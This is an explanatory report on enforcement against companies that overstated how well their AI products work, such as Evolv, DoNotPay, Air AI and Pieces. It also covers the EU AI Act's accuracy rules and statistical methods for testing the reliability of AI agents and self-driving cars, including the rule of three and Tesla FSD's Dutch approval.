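Evolv's Express scanners screen people as they walk into schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them.

In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the students set it off, a school with 1,000 students would have about 500 false alarms to check every morning, which would be very hard to do with 70% less labour. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives and might need extra staff.

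Setting a scanner to miss fewer weapons causes more false alarms, so Evolv might have been able to support its promises about detection and false alarms separately, at different settings. To support them together, it needed a test in which a single setting met both. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in which the scanners detected knives 58% of the time and missed two small handguns. NBC 5 Chicago found that Evolv published a 25-page report in which the scanners did fairly well, but withheld a 52-page one.

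Evolv settled with the FTC in November 2024. The order bans it from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, speed, labour costs or test results, and lets some schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It stressed in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is consistent with the case, because a scanner can find many weapons and still fall far short of "all". But the FTC did dispute one of Evolv's main selling points, that its "weapons detection" differs from a metal detector. In a passage of the complaint quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanners detect only metal.

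### A "robot lawyer" that no lawyer had checked

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", typically for $36 every two months. It promised legal documents tailored to each customer's case, including "ironclad" demand letters. Its website attributed a quote praising the service to the Los Angeles Times, but the quote came from a high-school student's post on a site the newspaper runs for young people.

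According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, when a customer wanted to sue someone for assault, the company's chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident and produced a half-page letter containing that phrase and a demand for money. If the customer added a question, the chatbot replied with an irrelevant message about profile settings.

DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed like a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the documents. The FTC published no error rate and didn't need one for its case, because a company that compares its product with a lawyer has to test it against lawyers. For example, DoNotPay could have asked experienced attorneys to grade letters written by its service and by lawyers, without telling them which were which.

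The final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming, without sufficient evidence, to perform like a real lawyer (FTC, 2025). The payment equals a year's fees from about 900 subscribers. Techdirt called it "small potatoes" for a company that had raised more than $25 million. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

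### An agent for sales calls

The case closest to today's AI agents involved Air AI, which sold software to make and answer sales calls. The company claimed that its agent could talk like a real person for 10 to 40 minutes, with "infinite memory" and "perfect recall". It also claimed that the agent could act across more than 5,000 applications and do a full-time employee's "entire job" without training or management.

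The FTC (2025) alleged that the agent often couldn't place a call, book an appointment, write down an email address or answer questions accurately. Customers had to script an answer to every possible question. One customer spent months preparing a test agent to answer a building company's questions about floor plans. The agent read private parts of its script aloud, hung up on people and made up answers, so the customer never showed it to the company.

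These customers' accounts are good evidence against "zero ramp up time", but they don't show how often the agent failed across all its calls, and the FTC gave no failure rate. Much of the case also concerned Air AI's promises of high earnings and refunds, so it is weaker evidence about reliability than the product description might suggest. Still, DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, had predicted earlier that month that the FTC might turn to AI agents and exaggerated productivity claims.

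In March 2026 Air AI accepted an $18 million judgment. The FTC suspended all but $50,000 of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay. Air AI had taken in about $19 million, according to CFO Dive. The owners can no longer sell business opportunities, but they can sell AI agents if they describe them truthfully.

### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

State regulators can bring similar cases. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Hallucinations are false statements that an AI system makes up, and Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate.

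Such a rate means little without its definition. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 patient summaries, each with 50 statements. They find one false statement in each of 300 summaries, and five of those false statements could seriously harm the patient. The following rates are all correct.

| What the vendor counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Summaries with a false statement | 3% |
| False statements among all statements | 0.06% |
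| Summaries with a dangerous false statement | 0.05% |
| Dangerous false statements among all statements | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

In this example, about three in every 100 summaries would contain a mistake, though a doctor who reads "one in 100,000" may expect to go years without seeing one. The result also depends on who decides what is "severe" and whether the vendor counts mistakes before or after a clinician corrects the draft. Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" for chatbots differently, so readers can't compare its figures with Pieces'.

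A rate this low is also hard to establish. Even if reviewers found no severe mistakes, they would have to check about 300,000 items to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

Pieces paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. The settlement requires the company, if it advertises such a measure, either to explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Texas did not publish its own measurement, so the true rate remains unknown. But the remedy suits the problem well, because a hospital that knows the definition can work out what the number means for its own patients.

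### The change of direction in 2025

The FTC announced the DoNotPay case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases brought under then-chair Lina Khan. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its past investigations and orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, another company from the 2024 group. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature for producing customer reviews. In the original case, the FTC said that subscribers could generate unlimited detailed reviews from very little input and that some had produced tens of thousands. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had voted against the order, and Ferguson became chairman in 2025.

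The FTC objected in its Rytr order that customers could use the company's tool to deceive other people. Nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating how well the tool worked, so the order's cancellation is little evidence of how the agency will treat false accuracy figures.

Before he chaired the FTC, Ferguson supported its case against DoNotPay. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he favoured holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as everyone else, but said Congress had not authorised regulating AI as such. Under his chairmanship, the agency finished the Workado case and brought the one against Air AI.

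On one reading of this record, enforcement has continued and even grown. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025 and concludes that scrutiny has intensified. Many of the recent cases involved claims made to businesses, so an AI vendor can't assume the rules protect only households. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied deceptive sales material for others to use.

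The other reading is that the agency still pursues obvious falsehoods but has become less willing to burden the AI industry. The Action Plan supports this reading. Some of the later cases also began under the previous administration. For example, FTC staff had saved copies of Workado's website in October 2023. The number of cases depends on what one counts. In August 2025, Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New AI Washing Case* called Air AI the third such case under the Trump administration. Larger totals probably include schemes that mainly promised buyers an income and mentioned AI as part of the pitch.

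The first reading fits the performance cases better. The FTC approved all four under chairs from both parties, and no commissioner dissented on whether the claims were deceptive. That agreement became weaker evidence as the commission shrank, with only two members voting on the Air AI settlement. The record doesn't show whether the FTC would act against a large developer whose claims were misleading but carefully worded.

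### Claims to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with false claims made to investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI, and the two firms paid a combined $400,000. The SEC later brought the Presto case, and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate.

The SEC's rules protect a product's buyers only indirectly. Presto's restaurant customers, for example, got no refunds from its settlement. But securities investigators can demand internal messages and performance data, so their cases sometimes reveal more about how a product works than advertising cases do. Fleischaker writes that misstatements about AI are a priority for the SEC's technology unit, and that shareholders also brought several lawsuits in 2026.

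### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

American regulators usually have to find a suspicious claim and then ask for the evidence. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will require the maker of a "high-risk" AI system to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in its instructions. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing people's credit and detecting cheating in exams.

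The duty does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026 for uses like these and in August 2027 for AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Once the duty applies, a company that breaks it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is lower for small firms.

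The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number, and makers can largely choose their own measure until there are common standards. A company could still report the most favorable figure in the table of hallucination rates, but it would have to name the measure behind it. Pieces agreed to do that only after an investigation.

The duty also covers few of the products in this report. The EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle-approval rules, so the AI Act won't require Tesla to declare an accuracy figure for FSD. A general office agent or an automated sales caller is normally not high-risk. A consumer legal service like DoNotPay normally isn't either, because the Act's category for legal AI covers tools for courts. The duty wouldn't apply to a text detector for marketers, but it might apply to one that a school used to catch cheating in exams.

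### Small companies and late orders

Buyers in the four FTC cases waited a long time for help. The table measures each wait from the earliest date the FTC gave for the claims or for affected customers to the date it announced the settlement.

| Company | Start | Settlement | Delay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | November 2022 | April 2025 | About 2½ years | None |
| Evolv | April 2022 | November 2024 | About 2½ years | None |
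| DoNotPay | 2021 | September 2024 | About 3 years | $193,000 |
| Air AI | February 2023 | March 2026 | About 3 years | $50,000 |

AI products change quickly, so the version that customers bought may no longer exist by the time of a settlement. Workado had stopped making its 98% claim ten months before the FTC announced the case. By contrast, DoNotPay told California's bar association in January 2022 that it would stop calling itself a robot lawyer, but was still using the term in late 2023.

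The payments are small partly because the law limits what the FTC can recover. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to recover customers' money, which was how it had mostly done so in court. The FTC can still seek money when a company breaks certain rules, including the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which it cited against Air AI for misrepresenting how well the product performed.

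Even letting the schools out of their Evolv contracts was controversial. Holyoak objected that this "rewrites existing contracts", which she thought the FTC had no power to do under Section 13(b). Ferguson supported the order but called it a close question. He reasoned that Evolv was still deceiving the schools by holding them to contracts it had won with false claims. If a court agrees with Holyoak, the FTC will lose one of its few ways to help customers under contract for a product that doesn't work as advertised.

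Settlements also leave the facts less certain than a trial would. Evolv never had to defend its detection rates in court, and no judge decided how much testing a "robot lawyer" needs. A company may settle even when the case against it is weak, because fighting would cost more, so a settlement doesn't prove the allegations. The Workado case is the best supported of the four because the damaging test results were public before the FTC became involved.

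No regulator has yet brought a case against a large developer over its performance claims. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's agents concerns what the agents did, not whether OpenAI advertised their reliability truthfully. The FTC may be investigating such claims privately, as it rarely announces a substantiation inquiry before finishing it.

Leading developers also make claims that are harder to attack. OpenAI's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 was a real result in a disclosed harness. To challenge it, the FTC would have to show that reasonable buyers took it as a promise about something else, such as how dependably the model does office work. The FTC has also long been cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that customers buy often and can easily judge, since a seller who disappoints them loses repeat business. A $20 chatbot subscription is cheap, but a customer can't easily judge an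 agent that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand tasks.

In a statement on AI bias, the FTC took a broader view of implied claims. It argued that AI companies that promote their models as accurate also imply that the answers won't have a liberal slant, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, which criticises the argument. By the same reasoning, the FTC could argue at least as plausibly that a company advertising an agent for a job implies that the agent does the job dependably.

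The National Advertising Division, an industry body, has so far come closer than any regulator to testing a large company's claims about workplace AI. It reviews American advertisements, usually after a competitor complains, and cannot impose penalties. According to Fleischaker, it repeatedly objects to demonstrations that a product can't consistently match and to productivity claims based only on users' impressions. In 2025 it examined Microsoft's claim that between 67% and 75% of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. It found that the survey measured users' beliefs about their productivity, not the productivity itself. The two can differ, as they did in METR's first trial, where programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to change its advertising.

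## How can an outsider check what a vendor says?

The reviewers who objected to Microsoft's Copilot survey looked at how the company had arrived at its figure and saw that it measured users' beliefs. They needed no secret data for this. Outsiders can reject many claims this way, before anyone runs a test.

Some claims have to be tested in trials, and rarer failures take more trials to measure. A business can check whether an AI agent fails once in 100 requests by giving it about 1,000 requests. Checking a self-driving car's rate of fatal crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles, which only a large fleet can drive, so an outsider needs the company's records, many of which companies and regulators keep secret.

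### A procedure in seven steps

The same steps work for a car and for an AI agent.

1. Restate the claim as something measurable. "Safer than a human driver" might become "fewer airbag crashes per million miles".
2. Fix the operating conditions and the comparison. For a robotaxi, a fair comparison might be people driving cars of a similar age on the same streets.
3. Decide how many trials or miles to examine, and which results would count for or against the claim.
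4. Obtain the data, or access to the system.
5. Run the test, or redo the vendor's calculation.
6. Report how uncertain the result is.
7. Repeat the check after updates.

A tester should write down the first three decisions before seeing any results. Tesla's safety advantage shrank from ten times to about two times as the comparison became fairer, so a tester who chooses the comparison afterwards can heavily influence the result. If the vendor agrees to the plan in advance, it will also be harder for it to call the test unfair later.

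Redoing a calculation is usually the easiest check. Marco Benedetti reduced Tesla's "ten times" figure to about three, without testing any cars, by counting airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison. But a recalculation can't recover crashes that the company never recorded.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. Its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% and a tester sees no failures in *n* runs, the tester can rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

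If a system completes *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Fifty flawless demonstrations therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. Supporting a claim of under 1% takes about 300 flawless runs.

Each failure makes the test longer:

| Failures seen | Runs needed to show a rate under 1% | Runs needed to show a rate under 0.1% |
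|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance. Someone who plans 300 runs, extends to 475 after one failure and to 630 after a second will wrongly pass an agent with a 1% failure rate about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same rule to self-driving cars for RAND, a US research organisation. They took the rates for human drivers in 2013 and asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single failure to show that it did no worse. Their formula gives these distances:

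| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

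Companies now have much larger fleets. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so it can cover 275 million in about 16 months. But it carries paying passengers on those drives, so the public uses the service before the evidence exists. Waymo has driven 271 million miles in total, which is close to the distance in the table, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. With one death, even in a crash another driver caused, the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

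A company needs fewer miles to prove its cars are safer than average if they are much safer. If a fleet truly had 80% fewer deaths per mile, the company would have nearly a 90% chance of proving it safer than average within about 580 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of five billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that RAND used a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate with only a few crashes. The paper proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

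The human death rate RAND uses as a benchmark includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out would lower that rate and raise the number of miles a car company needs to demonstrate safety.

### What an update does to the evidence

A clean record applies only to the software version that produced it. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software release, so even a company with a good record can make its product worse with one update.

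Frequent updates make some claims impossible to prove for any single version. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every two months. Each version will cover about 35 million miles, a distance over which average human driving leads to about 0.4 deaths. No version will reach the 275 million miles without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Anyone who adds up the miles from several versions is assuming that the updates did not make the cars more dangerous.

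A tester can check that assumption for common failures by keeping a fixed set of cases and running the old and new versions on all of them. If the new version passes all 300 cases that the old one passed, the update has probably broken fewer than 1% of such cases. The tester should also add new cases each time, in case the vendor has tuned the product to the old ones.

The tester also needs to know which updates call for a new test. On 3 November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, announced that it had approved the new name for FSD and the 10% limit on speeding that Tesla had agreed with Germany. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla had asked for the changes. The speeding margin also returns to zero whenever the car starts. According to a Chinese news report, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026), RDW did not expect the changes to harm the car's driving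 and left the original approval unchanged.

That seems reasonable for a lower speed setting, but it would be much harder to justify for an update that changes how the car recognises pedestrians. During the original review, Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air updates. An RDW employee replied that the agency did not want to "dive too deep in technical details", according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026).

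### An acceptance test for a customer-service agent

Suppose a retailer wants to buy an agent that its vendor calls "99% reliable". The retailer first has to ask what the agent does 99% of the time. A measurable answer might be that, for at least 99% of the requests the retailer normally receives, the agent leaves the customer's account in the correct state, follows the retailer's refund policy and needs no help from staff. If the policy says that a person must handle a complaint, passing it to staff counts as a success.

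The retailer then draws 1,000 requests at random from the past three months and gives the agent a copy of the customer database to work on. The vendor can see what kinds of request the test includes, but not the requests themselves. Both sides agree on how to interpret the result before the test starts.

| Failures in 300 runs | Failures in 1,000 runs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | The failure rate is probably below 1% |
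| 1 to 6 | 5 to 15 | The test can't settle the claim |
| 7 or more | 16 or more | The failure rate is probably above 1% |

The middle row is wide because proving a claim is harder than failing to disprove it. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of runs, as advertised, has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Even an agent that fails in 0.1% of runs has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. A retailer that insists on 300 clean runs is therefore asking for a much better product than the vendor promised. It may have good reason to, but the contract should make this clear.

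The larger test is also more likely to catch an exaggerated claim. If the agent actually fails 2% of the time, twice the advertised rate, the 300-run test has about a 39% chance of exposing the exaggeration, and the 1,000-run test has about an 84% chance.

The 1,000 requests should all be different. Running 200 requests five times each also makes 1,000 runs, but if the agent always handles a given request the same way, only 200 of those runs are independent trials. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be 1.5%, not 0.3%.

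Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. The retailer could run 100 of the requests five times each, rewording some and making the order database fail during others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends this combination to NIST, the US standards agency, which is drafting voluntary guidance on testing language models. Rewording is especially worth testing because it caused more problems for the agents in Princeton's own tests than broken tools did.

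Someone also has to play the customer. Another language model could do this, but Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. An error of that size would be too large for testing a claim about 1%. In the same study, agents did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of standard American English, with a similar pattern for Indian English. The retailer should therefore have people play at least some of the customers and use the wording that real customers used.

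Then the staff have to grade the results. If they wrongly fail 1% of the good ones, a perfect agent will appear to have ten failures in 1,000 conversations, so a second person should recheck every failure. Someone should also recheck a random sample of the passes, since a grader can miss a wrong refund at the end of a polite conversation.

Simple agreement between two graders means little when almost everything passes. Two people who each passed 99% of conversations at random would agree on 98% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 when a score will decide whether a company deploys an agent, and 0.67 for exploratory work, though these thresholds are a matter of judgment. Caban found no measure of this kind in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents.

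The retailer should also sort failures by the harm they do. A clumsy reply is a nuisance, but sending one customer's address to another may be unlawful. If none of the 1,000 runs had a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30 serious failures a month for a retailer with 10,000 monthly requests.

It would take 30,000 clean runs to bring that limit down to one a month. A fixed rule often takes less testing. For example, the payment system could refuse any refund above $100 unless an employee approves it. Ordinary software enforces such a rule the same way every time, so a tester can check it with a few attempts.

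If the agent fails nine of the 1,000 requests, an honest report would give the version, the dates of the requests, the kinds of failure, and a likely range of 0.4% to 1.7% for the true failure rate. The retailer hasn't confirmed "99% reliable", but it has ruled out reliability as low as 95%. That may be enough if employees will review the agent's work.

### Who does the checking, and who pays?

Few buyers will run such a test themselves, so most rely on someone else's. They can judge the result more easily if they know who paid for the testing, who chose the tests and what the public can see.

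| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification of cars | The carmaker, then taxpayers for later checks | The carmaker, within federal standards | Investigations, recalls and partly redacted crash reports |
| European type approval | The carmaker | The regulator, after talks with the carmaker | The decision and few test results |
| Consumer tests of cars | Mostly insurers or motoring clubs | The testing body | Methods and results by model |
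| Outside tests of AI models | Universities, non-profits or AI companies | Usually the evaluator | Usually scores and methods, sometimes with redactions |
| Safety case | The vendor | The vendor | Often a summary or nothing |
| Audit | Usually the company under audit | The company and the auditor | Often a summary |

#### Type approval and self-certification

In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own cars and NHTSA checks them once they are on the road. In the EU, a national authority must approve a model or component before anyone can sell it. RDW describes this difference in its account of the FSD approval and warns that the American and European versions have different software and functions, so test results for one don't automatically apply to the other.

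RDW spent more than 18 months examining FSD. In its June explanation, it reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe. RDW compared FSD test cars with the newest Teslas without FSD, which avoids comparing new cars with old ones. But test drivers may differ from ordinary owners, and researchers questioned Tesla's own European comparison for that reason, according to Claims Journal.

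The 1.8 million kilometres are too few to show much about crashes. American drivers average fewer than one reported injury over that distance, about 1.1 million miles. RDW's test runs may be better evidence, because a tester can make a pedestrian dummy step out on every run, while an ordinary driver might not face that emergency for years. Passing 1,000 well-chosen tests would be impressive, but RDW hasn't published which situations it tested or how often the car failed.

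In April, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", a stronger claim than its June conclusion. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* points out that the agency gave no data for either statement.

European carmakers also pay for the regulator's work, which gives them a chance to argue about how much of it is necessary. In April 2025 Tesla called RDW's bill of €365,000 for five months an "extremely high cost" and said it would not pay until it saw each employee's hours. A week later, Lambert reports, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the agency could "adjust or reduce the required effort". Tesla also wanted RDW to accept Tesla's test reports instead of sending an inspector, and RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely.

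Five experts on the regulation of autonomous vehicles told Reuters that the emails raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine during an assessment and does not compromise its independence. It also denied that Tesla had given it misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

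The emails are a good reason to ask for the test results, because an outsider can't otherwise tell whether RDW cut unnecessary paperwork or a useful test. They don't show that RDW approved an unsafe system, and the review took a year and a half even though Tesla had pressed for a quick decision.

Other countries' approvals are less reassuring than their number suggests. Ten EU countries had accepted the system by early November, IT之家 reported. *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Finland later recognised the Dutch approval too, although its transport agency had earlier raised concerns about steep, winding roads. Regulators elsewhere rely heavily on the Dutch research, according to Claims Journal, so their approvals are far from independent tests.

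RDW still monitors the cars and requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD available in the Netherlands, "without any relevant incidents". In late November the agency again said it had not needed to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

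By the rule of three, no incidents in 24 million kilometres would put the upper limit on the incident rate at about one every 5 million miles. That is roughly how often FSD cars have a major collision in North America. The Dutch record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the European version does better. RDW also hasn't defined a "relevant" incident, so readers can't tell which crashes RDW would leave out.

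American self-certification does less than European approval to stop a dangerous product before it goes on sale, but US agencies publish more about what happens afterwards. NHTSA's public files describe FSD's trouble with glare and red lights. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) notes that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes after an approval. A European buyer may therefore learn more about FSD's weaknesses from American investigators than from the regulator that approved it, even though the software differs between the two markets.

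#### Consumer tests

AAA and IIHS choose their own car tests and publish the results, including ones that vendors might not like. Anyone with the same car model and equipment can repeat the tests. The two organizations have found problems that would not appear on a carmaker's specification sheet, such as a car that brakes in time at 30 mph but crashes at 40 mph.

But their tests are too small to measure the rate of rare crashes. Carmakers can also tune a car to a published test, so a good score may not carry over to a slightly different situation. Changing the speeds and targets from time to time helps prevent this.

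Outsiders can learn a lot about driver assistance by driving a car that has it. In September, Claims Journal reported that a Belgian safety group had found Tesla's system often misreads speed limits. The group could check this without Tesla's internal records, because the car displays the limit it has read and the tester can see the sign.

#### Outside tests of AI models

AI agents for office work normally need no approval before sale. Universities, non-profits and commercial firms test them instead, and usually choose the tasks. Some of these testers, such as Toloka, depend on AI developers for business.

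An evaluator can buy access to a released agent like anyone else, which makes testing it much easier than testing a fleet of robotaxis. But the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to learn about its unreleased models, its internal incidents or how often its staff step in. In its study of Anthropic, METR could weigh evidence that the company redacted from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

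#### Safety cases and audits

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The vendor breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can check, and each needs its own tests. A robotaxi company might argue that its cars recognise school buses, stop for them, and stay stopped even if a remote assistant gives bad advice.

A safety case helps when failures are too rare to count, because a critic can challenge one part of the argument without waiting for a crash. The Austin incident, in which a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer about a school bus, would have disproved the last part of the argument. But the vendor writes the safety case and can leave out a hazard it hasn't thought of, so an outsider should check for missing hazards as well as test the stated claims.

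Aviation regulators combine this kind of analysis with numerical targets. The Princeton researchers note that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, and that the targets are stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. They suggest a similar approach for AI agents. An agent that moves money would then need far more evidence of reliability than one that drafts emails, which could fail fairly often.

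An audit checks whether a company did what it says it did. An auditor might compare crash reports with repair invoices, or confirm that staff had the training the company describes. The result depends heavily on which question the auditor examines. For example, TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's remote assistance, but the published summary doesn't show how often the cars use it.

### Getting the data

The biggest obstacle is usually access to data, since the arithmetic is simple and many of the testing methods are well known. RDW says it can't release its FSD test documents because it has to protect Tesla's commercial secrets. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, gave Reuters similar answers.

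In April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document and said Tesla could not send more information until the matter was clear. RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. It had already refused to discuss details of the pending application in November 2025, when it responded to Tesla's public announcement of a date for the decision.

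Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European rules for automated driving, sees no reason to keep the tests and Tesla's results secret. RDW did not explain to Reuters how its conclusions about the car's performance could reveal anything commercially sensitive.

The European Transport Safety Council had asked for much of this information within a week of the approval. Its letter, ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), is a useful model for anyone questioning a vendor. It asks, for example:

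- whether FSD improves safety beyond the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires;
- how quickly drivers react with their hands off the wheel, and whether the system notices a phone in their hand;
- whether RDW tested the system at night and in other EU countries;
- how RDW dealt with the problems that NHTSA was investigating;
- whether drivers come to rely on the system too much after weeks or months.

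A regulator could answer most of the letter's questions without revealing how Tesla's software works. In its June explanation, RDW answered the question about monitoring after approval but gave no reaction times or test results.

Governments may soon vote on EU-wide approval, which needs the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the population. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outsiders no formal chance to ask questions. A yes vote would also require the European Commission to start adapting the general rules, so the decision could affect other carmakers' systems.

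In the United States, the main missing figure is mileage. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report their number of vehicles, miles driven, road types and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also asked for reports of incidents without a crash, such as a vehicle blocking an ambulance. Senator Markey's office notes in the letter that NHTSA doesn't require companies to have their safety statistics independently verified. NHTSA has described its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, so it would have to change the order's purpose as well as its reporting forms to support such comparisons.

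### Reasons for secrecy and ways around it

Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy. Detailed test reports can show competitors how a product works. Crash videos and customer-service logs contain personal information. AI evaluators also keep some of their tasks secret, because a developer could train a model on them. A company that publishes its failures may also look worse than companies that hide theirs.

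These reasons are strongest for software, designs and raw recordings, and much weaker for crash counts, miles driven or the share of tests a car passed. Tesla already publishes crash rates when it wants to show that FSD is safe, so it can hardly argue that all such figures are secret.

Someone who has seen confidential data can sometimes correct a public claim without releasing the data. Norway's road authority reviewed the data that RDW had shared and told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than those data do, but it gave no figures to show how large the difference is.

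A university could do the same job more thoroughly. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council suggested that Tesla "give the data to a university" and have a qualified researcher verify them. The researcher would sign a confidentiality agreement, examine the individual records and publish only totals and rates.

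The result would be worth little unless the researchers chose the comparison themselves and were free to publish an unfavourable answer. Their funding should not depend on what they find. The company could check the report for trade secrets before publication, but it should not be able to change the conclusions.

The researchers would also need to check that the company's data was complete. They could collect 50 crashes from police or insurance files and look for each one in the data. If all 50 were there, the company would probably be missing fewer than 6% of such crashes, by the rule of three again. If ten were missing, the researchers would already know that the crash rate in the company's data was too low.

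Carmakers already accepted a similar arrangement when they shared equipment records for MITRE's study of automatic braking. MITRE published only a combined result, which gives buyers a reliable estimate of how well the feature works overall but doesn't help them choose between brands.

If a company won't release its records, outside researchers can write the analysis program and have the company run it under supervision. Journalists and campaigners can request public records, which is how Reuters obtained Tesla's correspondence with regulators. This works only for documents that a public body holds and is willing or required to disclose.

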